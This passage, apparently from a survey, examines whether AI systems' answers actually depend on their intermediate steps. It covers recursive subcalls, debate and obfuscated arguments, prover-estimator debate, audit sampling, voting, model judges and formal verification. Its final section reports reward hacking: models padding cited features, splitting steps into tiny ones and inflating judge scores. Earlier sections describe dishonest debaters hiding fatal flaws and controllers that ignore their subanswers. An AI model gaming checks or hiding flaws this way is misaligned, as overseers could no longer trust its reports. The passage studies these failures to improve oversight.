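Missing context can even look like an improvement in faithfulness. In another experiment, users described their views on philosophy, politics or language technology and then asked a related question. A model that wasn't influenced by these views should disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed 14.7 percent of the time when it used factored decomposition and 4.7 percent when it used chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this difference as greater faithfulness, because the model openly discussed the users' views in its reasoning. It probably disagreed more often under factored decomposition only because the subquestions didn't convey those views.

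All these figures come from one model answering short questions, most of which it could answer anyway. Long documents are a harder test, and there are results for much stronger models.

### Taking the subcalls away

In Zhang and colleagues' system for long inputs, the controller starts with little more than the document's length and opening. Information about the rest can reach the answer only through the controller's code or subcalls, so the controller can't simply read the document and ignore the subanswers.

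However, the subcalls usually receive the user's question. The system prompt contains sample programs that send it to every subcall along with a piece of the text. In one, subcalls go through the first Harry Potter novel section by section to find out whether Gryffindor won the House Cup because they led. Each call receives this question and one section, and the call for the last section also receives the notes from the earlier ones. Because each call has the question, it may answer from what the model learned about the novel in training instead of from its section, and the last call may simply follow the notes.

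Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without subcalls, so the controller could only search the text with code and read the excerpts it printed. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its subcalls. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5, no subcalls | GPT-5, with subcalls | Qwen3-Coder, no subcalls | Qwen3-Coder, with subcalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
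| Finding facts spread over 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| Labelling and counting nearly every line | 36.0 | 56.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Listing pairs of entries that fit a description | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

Subcalls made little difference when the task was to find facts in documents, because code can locate a passage and the controller can read it. They helped most when the system had to judge the meaning of nearly every line, which keyword searches do badly. The last two tasks had only 50 and 20 questions, so the size of those gains is uncertain.

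Removing all subcalls, like taking the crop tool away from a vision model, shows how much the system gains from having them, but not whether a particular answer followed from what they returned. Checking that requires tracing individual runs.

In one run, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a Philippine town festival named after a vegetable stew. The question named neither the stew nor the town, but the controller's first search included "dinengdeng", the name of a stew, and "Agoo", the name of a town, before it had read any articles. A subcall then read an article from the search results and returned the winner's name. The name almost certainly came from the article, but the steps don't explain why the controller searched for Agoo. Two more subcalls confirmed the name, but this confirmation is weaker than it looks, because one reread the same article and the other only shortened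 the name found in that rereading.

A more revealing failure occurred in a run with Qwen3-Coder, which had to list pairs of users who had asked certain types of questions. Subcalls labelled the questions, and the controller's code built the list of pairs from the labels and stored it in a variable. The controller then repeated much of this work several times with further subcalls. In the end it wrote its own answer, which was wrong, instead of returning the stored list. Someone who read only the early steps would have thought they produced the answer.

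This was possible because the system lets the controller finish in two ways. It can return a stored variable that the code computed from the subanswers, or it can write the answer directly, in which case the answer need not depend on them. The recursive visual programs of Ge and colleagues use only the first, stricter method, because the program's code combines the subanswers. But if the new code for a subquestion only asks the same question again, the system sends the whole subquestion to a vision-language model, which answers it without separate intermediate steps.

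### A stricter division of labor

Zhang and colleagues came closer to closing both leaks in an experiment on long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. They instructed the controller to give each subcall one self-contained part, along with any earlier answers it needed. Only a planning call received the whole problem, and it had to list the parts without solving them. The controller then had to assemble the final answer by looking up stored values, without doing any reasoning.

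GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent of the problems on its own, 50.6 percent with subcalls, and 65.6 percent with subcalls and these instructions. Similar instructions without subcalls lowered its score to 28.6 percent. Dividing up the work evidently helps when a problem is too long to solve reliably in one context, even though it reduced accuracy on the short questions of 2023. The system with subcalls could also run Python, so separation may not explain the whole gain. On math problems, the system scored 5.6 percent, much worse than GPT-5.2 alone, until it received the instructions, which raised its score to 32.0 percent.

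If the controller followed the instructions, the final answer would depend on the subanswers much as a program's output depends on its variables. But the controller could still write anything to the answer file, and the scores don't show how often it followed the instructions.

The instructions also suggest checking a subanswer by asking again in different words. A separate context stops the second call from copying the first, but if both calls use the same model, they may give the same wrong answer. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), for example, uses the same model for the controller and all the subcalls.

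More levels of subcalls don't reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues let subcalls make their own subcalls, up to three levels deep, GPT-5's score on the task with pairs rose from 58.0 to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task fell from 48.0 to 32.0, because its frequent coding errors now also occurred inside the subcalls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant subcalls, which cost money and make it harder for a reader to work out which calls mattered.

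### Teams that all know the question

Many current agent systems have a controller that assigns work to subagents, which can search, run code and report back. This resembles factored decomposition, except that the subagents may know the original question. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the subagent prompt for a set of general assistant tasks contains the assigned subtask, some context and the "Original Question (for reference)". *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) divides a task into a hierarchy and assigns a separate orchestrator to each subtask at the lowest level. Each orchestrator receives the original task, its own objective and summaries of the results it builds on, then combines its workers' reports into one result with references to the evidence.

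A subagent that sees the original question knows the purpose of its work, so it can resolve an ambiguous instruction, which the isolated calls in the 2023 experiments couldn't do. But sharing the question also exposes the subagent to information that isolation withheld. If the question contains the user's guess, the subagent can look for evidence that supports the guess, and its report will look like an independent finding.

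*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes the opposite design, in which each subcall, at every level, reads only its own subproblem. But the outermost context still contains the original question, so the model can ignore the subcalls' answers when it produces the final answer.

### Steps that look sound and hide a flaw

Even if the answer follows only from the subanswers, it can be wrong, and it may be practically impossible to find which subanswer caused the error.

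Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran into this problem while testing debate, a method for supervising AI systems. Two debaters defend opposing answers and keep dividing the dispute into smaller claims until a human judge can decide one of them directly. People played both the debaters and the judge, and many of the questions were physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

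In their recipe, the debater starts with a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and give real support to the answer. The debater then defends that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

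Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help. For example, if one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 random steps has a 2 percent chance of finding it. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, and can then say only that each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about an argument with 1,000 correct steps.

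Prime numbers are a real example. A fast test can show that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime and split the claim into "it has no factor below X" and "it has no factor above X". At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which, and that is much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is unusually hard. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

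An honest expert may have to argue for an answer differently from how they reached it, since experts often rely on intuitions that a layperson can't check. That difference therefore isn't a reliable sign of an obfuscated argument. In the physics debates, the honest arguments became long too. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to favor the right side.

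A controller could cause the same problem without dishonesty, by writing subquestions that the model can answer plausibly but not reliably. Barnes and Christiano expect the problem to affect both debate and methods that build answers from subquestions. Their evidence comes from people debating a small number of problems, so it doesn't show how often language models would produce such arguments. It does show that people can't trust an argument just because each step seems reasonable when they read it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it.

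### Rewarding only errors that someone can locate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on the second of these conditions with a protocol that doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and divides it into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities, and the process repeats with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly.

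In each round the prover also says whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low (s = 1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1). Its reward is proportional to

s · (m − p)

In the last round, m is 1 if the human judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, the system draws answers to the subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities, and m is 1 if those answers make the current claim true. The prover can therefore take reward from the estimator when the estimator contradicts itself, but only if the prover can tell whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low.

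Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false conclusion with four subclaims. One of them is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can consistently say that the conclusion is false and give each subclaim a 75 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random, calls 75 percent too low and asks the judge, its average reward is

0.75 × (1 − 0.75) + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75) = 0

The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them. It also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches one sampled from the estimator's probability for the original question. This reward favors the right answer if the estimator is well calibrated.

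For an honest prover to win, the argument must be stable. If each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

ρ · ε

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. A conclusion that needs all of ten subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a 1 percent chance of error in each can add up to a 10 percent chance that the conclusion fails. The majority verdict of many studies is more robust. If two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that could come up.

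These assumptions protect correct arguments, and the estimator doesn't need them to resist false ones. If an argument is unstable or its subclaims are too hard, the protocol tends to reject it even when it is right. A long mathematical proof might be rejected this way because a single wrong step can overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such proofs and reserving debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

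Stability also affects how much training is needed. With d levels of subclaims, training takes on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has few subclaims.

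An error in the definition of stability invalidated the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and a revision dated July 2026 fixed both. Under the corrected theorem, when q is small, there is a good estimator that needs only moderately more computation than the prover. The proof constructs this estimator with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because every step requires the true answers. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator some other way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to future experiments. They also guarantee correct answers only on average, and only if the human judgments at the end are reliable.

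## What would have to be checked in each design?

The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved has not yet been tested in experiments, so people who rely on today's systems have to check the three conditions themselves: that the program expresses the question, that each module computes what it is named for, and that nothing outside the stated steps determines the answer. In visual programs, the first condition is most in doubt; in jointly trained networks, the second; and in tool-calling models and separate subcalls, the third.

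### Five checks and their blind spots

Scoring intermediate outputs against human labels tests the modules, but labeling takes a lot of work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, report over 500 hours of human labor for 1,860 steps of mathematical proofs written by language models, or about 16 minutes per step. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts label each of 8,509 steps by tool-using agents, and the experts agreed on 89.1 percent before discussing the rest. The labels are needed even when the final answer is right, because 4 to 14 percent of the steps in that study's successful runs were wrong, depending on the dataset. A good score also doesn't show that the system used its intermediate outputs, since it may return perfect bounding boxes and get its answer some other way.

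To test whether a program expresses the question, we can run it on new inputs for which rival programs would give different answers. Someone has to supply the right answer for each input, and the quality of the test depends on which rivals are considered. The street photograph rules out a program that counts everything red, because that program would also count the hydrant, but photographs in which only cars are red would not rule it out. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the program or a module was at fault, since they run together.

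To find out whether an answer depends on a step, a tester can replace the step's output and rerun the later steps. If `filter` returned two red cars and the tester deletes one, the answer should drop from 2 to 1. If it stays at 2, the system got the answer from something other than that output. The test requires access to the system in the middle of a run, and it doesn't show whether the original output was right. As with replaced crops, an odd replacement may confuse the model, and an unchanged answer may mean only that the step confirmed what the model had already worked out another way. The most informative replacement is a plausible one for which the tester knows the right new answer.

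Limiting each part's input blocks a path that information could take, but doesn't measure how much the part relied on that path. As with isolated subquestions, accuracy falls when a part needs the context it has lost. Information can still leak through the wording of a subquestion or the vector for a word, and a language model may have learned the answer in training.

A tester can check a part by reusing it in a question where a shortcut would fail. For example, "All the cars are red" exposed the `find` that returned only red cars. This test requires the right answer to the new question, but no labels for intermediate outputs. However, the tester has to suspect a shortcut before looking for a question that exposes it, and a pass rules out only that shortcut.

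### The weakest condition in each design

Jointly trained modules can end up doing something other than what they are named for, but researchers have checked them more thoroughly than the parts of newer systems. Subramanian and colleagues scored them against human labels, and Gupta and colleagues exposed a faulty `find` by reusing it in counting questions. Feeding `count` hand-marked boxes and then scrambled ones would also show directly how far it relies on `find`.

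Programs over ready-made models have frozen modules and a controller that usually can't see the picture, so the program is their weak point. ViUniT's generated pictures address this, and people have read some of the programs, but only ones written by small models. Programmers would have to read a random sample of a current controller's programs that gave right answers. Replacing outputs is unusually easy in this design. If the last lines are ordinary code, a tester can delete a box from a list and rerun only those lines, and anyone who reads the code can predict the result. The test is more informative when the program ends in a catch-all call such as `simple_query`. In text-only programs, the main danger is that the model worked out the answer beforehand. Amonkar and colleagues prevented this by withholding the names and times.

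In tool-calling models, the whole question is whether the answer depends on the tool. Visual Evidence Gain and the tests of CodeV replaced crops to find out, and *VisualNeedle* (2026) blacks them out. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, require a crop to pass two comparisons of this kind. U is the probability of the right answer when the model answers at once, receives the real crop or receives random patches of the same size:

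D = U_real − U_now

E = U_real − U_random

A positive D means that looking helped, and a positive E means that the content of the crop helped. Peng and colleagues call a crop spurious unless both differences exceed a small margin. By this measure, 47 to 84 percent of the calls by released open agents were spurious, averaged over three benchmarks. A crop that only confirms a settled answer also counts as spurious. Editing the crop so that the red car is green would show whether the model's answer would have changed.

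With separate subcalls, the final call can ignore the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested for this in a 2023 model, but some of the mistakes they added were in steps that didn't matter. A sharper test would change a value whose effect on the final answer is known. If the subanswer dated Paramore to 1990 instead of 2004, the final answer should be that The Shins did not come first. The subanswers can also be wrong. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) dealt with that in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by repeating every call and taking a vote.

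The last column of the table lists checks that would fill gaps left by these studies, though someone may have run them elsewhere.

| Design | Condition most in doubt | Checks performed | Checks proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained modules | Each module does what its name says | Human labels for outputs, and words hidden from modules (Subramanian and colleagues); `find` reused in counting questions (Gupta and colleagues) | Give `count` hand-marked boxes, then scrambled ones |
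| Visual programs | The program expresses the question | Generated test pictures, and people reading programs that gave right answers (Panagopoulou and colleagues) | Read a random sample of such programs from a current controller |
| Text-only programs | Nothing gets around the steps | Values withheld until the program runs (Amonkar and colleagues) | Rerun the same program with changed values |
| Tool-calling models | Nothing gets around the steps | Crops replaced (Wang and colleagues, Hou and colleagues) or blacked out (*VisualNeedle*); crops compared with answering at once (Peng and colleagues) | Edit crops so that they support another answer, including in closed models |
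| Separate subcalls | Nothing gets around the steps | Reasoning cut short or altered (Radhakrishnan and colleagues); votes on each step (Meyerson and colleagues) | Change one subanswer so that the final answer should change |

### How many audits are enough?

Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all right is

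0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

Whether errors at different steps are independent matters a great deal. If one run in a hundred went wrong at every step and the others never did, the error rate per step would still be 1 percent, but 99 percent of the runs would be right.

Now suppose that a share p of cases fails and someone audits n of them at random. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 audits, that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent:

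(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 300 random audits find no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 1 percent. That limit would be useful for programs that gave right answers but weak for single steps, because at an error rate of 1 percent per step, 63 percent of 100-step runs would contain a mistake.

For 95 percent of such runs to be free of errors, the error rate per step can't exceed about 0.05 percent. Showing that takes roughly 5,800 audits without a failure, or over 1,500 hours at 16 minutes each. The auditors could instead check 59 complete runs. If all 59 are right, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of runs fail. That is 5,900 steps, so the work is about the same, but the conclusion no longer depends on errors being independent.

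These figures assume that the auditors notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 clean audits put the limit at 2 percent instead of 1. The sample also has to come from the questions people will actually ask, and the audits have to be repeated whenever the model or prompt changes.

### Voting on a million steps

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without any disk lying on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, handled each move separately. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

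If a single call is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to one rival, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. For p = 0.99, this gives:

| Required lead | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,048,575 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 37% | practically never |
| 2 | 99% | practically never |
| 3 | 99.99% | 34% |
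| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The model's actual error rate was closer to one in a thousand, and at that rate a lead of three is enough. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that votes on a step are independent and that each is more likely right than wrong. If p is 0.4 on some step, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time with a lead of three and only 2 percent with a lead of ten, so more voting makes the result worse. A low average error rate doesn't rule out such steps. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes before the right answer won. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg.

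The system reduced shared mistakes by discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. When the researchers instead kept long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if their errors were independent.

The puzzle also suited voting because two moves are either identical or not, which made votes easy to count, and because people had supplied a correct strategy. If the strategy had been wrong, calls that followed it carefully would have agreed on wrong moves. Voting therefore tests whether a call carries out its subtask reliably, but not whether the question was split into the right subtasks.

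Elsewhere, errors overlap much more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. The number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes, and however many similar judges one adds, the total can't pass 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

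Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, on average. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that if one model votes repeatedly, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right.

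### When the judge is a model

Because human labels are expensive, researchers often have a language model judge the steps. Fan and colleagues compared the judgments of 20 models with their own human labels, which marked each step as correct, neutral or wrong. The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human labels on 81.6 percent of steps. It correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, in 65.8 percent of runs. The models were biased toward labeling steps correct.

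On the proofs of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong steps averaged 86.5 percent, and it scored 70.6 percent at locating the first error. Weaker models accepted almost every step. The two averages published for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the right steps and caught only about 10 percent of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over several quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than one judgment, and that letting the model reason longer about each proof helped much more.

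Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave three open models worked solutions of equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models accepted 92 to 98 percent of valid solutions that took the usual route, but rejected 76 to 85 percent of valid solutions that took a detour, such as doubling both sides first. Voting didn't fix this. With seven votes, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy in telling valid from invalid detours fell from 54 to 31 percent, while Qwen3-14B's barely changed.

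Those models are no longer the best available, but newer ones have similar trouble with a related task. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, led by GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether agents had completed their tasks. Across the models, these programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of the valid ones. The programs judged whole solutions, so these figures don't give an error rate for single steps.

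Even a much better judge couldn't certify a long run. Suppose it correctly judges 95 percent of good steps and 95 percent of bad ones. If its errors were independent, it would clear every step of a flawless 100-step run only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent of the time. If 1 percent of the steps were wrong, about five out of six of its warnings would be false alarms. It could still save people a lot of time by showing them where to look first.

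People can also audit the model judge. For *See2Think* (2026), which tests whether models use intermediate images, two annotators reviewed a model judge's scores for 240 runs. When the judge decided whether the tested model had used the returned image, they found its decision reasonable in 79.6 percent of cases and at least partly reasonable in 95 percent. These figures indicate how far to trust the judge's scores on that task, and a model judge used elsewhere needs a similar audit.

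### What a proof leaves open

Formal verification avoids both sampling and fallible judges, because a computer proves that a program meets a specification on every allowed input. The specification states precisely what the program's result must satisfy. Language models are getting good at writing code that passes this check. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models ready-made specifications and got verified programs for 82 percent of those in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.

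When the model also writes the specification, a passing proof may mean little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted ones didn't state any requirement for the result, so the proof covered only things like whether the program stops. Just 1.9 percent referred to a requirement in a separate specification. The earlier system's prompt hadn't asked for such requirements, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people count verified programs rather than the system. They add that a program can state a meaningful requirement without referring to a separate one.

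Every program in their own system had to refer to the specification, but 11.5 percent of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the proof. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) also describes the opposite failure, in which a correct program fails verification because the specification is wrong.

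One can test a specification like a program, by running it on new inputs. For that list, it should accept 7 and reject 0. Vempaty and colleagues recommend checking that a specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. This catches the careless specification above, but a subtler one can pass if no test case distinguishes it from the intended one. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats matching specifications to intentions as a grand challenge for the field.

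For a program that counts the red cars, a proof could establish that the code returns the number of boxes that passed both the car test and the color test. Nobody has formally defined a car in terms of pixels, so the proof couldn't establish that the boxes contain cars. The modules would still need human labels, and a person would still have to compare the specification with the question.

### When the check becomes the reward

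When a check reveals unfaithful steps, developers may want to train the model to pass it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could compute the true score exactly. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can list exactly which features settle each decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing those features.

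One flawed check rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowered the reward, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features where three were enough. The check's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87. Rewarding only correct decisions soon stopped helping because every attempt earned the reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

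Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training by measuring how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations. The padded check did so 21 percent of the time, and the reward for right decisions did so 50 percent of the time, which is chance level. In further runs with other models and settings, the padded check always did some harm, but the amount varied. A language model acting as judge did no harm in this setting, but it did in *VeriGate* (2026), where a model trained entirely on the scores of a step judge earned rapidly rising scores while its answers hardly improved.

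Rewards for steps are easy to game because the model decides what counts as a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the reward depended on the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many tiny ones. Under another reward formula, they put the whole solution in one step and scored one out of one.

Replacing outputs is harder to game, and Peng and colleagues use it as a reward in training. In a run with a right answer, a crop gets a bonus if both D and E exceed the margin. All other crops get a small penalty. Before training, 10 to 12 percent of the model's crops passed both comparisons, and afterward 64 to 69 percent did. Accuracy on three benchmarks was 6.3 to 9.4 points higher than with a reward for right answers alone. Both versions started from the same model and used the same questions and training budget, so the comparison comes close to the matched training runs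 that Wang and colleagues called for.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the rise in useful crops, because useful crops are measured with the same comparison that the reward uses. A model could raise D by not settling on an answer until after the crop, and it could raise E by becoming more easily confused by random patches. Nothing suggests that these effects explain the whole improvement, but we can't rule that out from the score alone.

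A stronger check helps but doesn't end the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained with a stronger checker still earned some credit that a panel of other judges rejected. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some responses during training and using the results to correct the reward. Anyone who trains a model on one check also needs a second check that the model has never been rewarded for passing. For Peng and colleagues' model, the second check could be the edited crop in which the red car is green.
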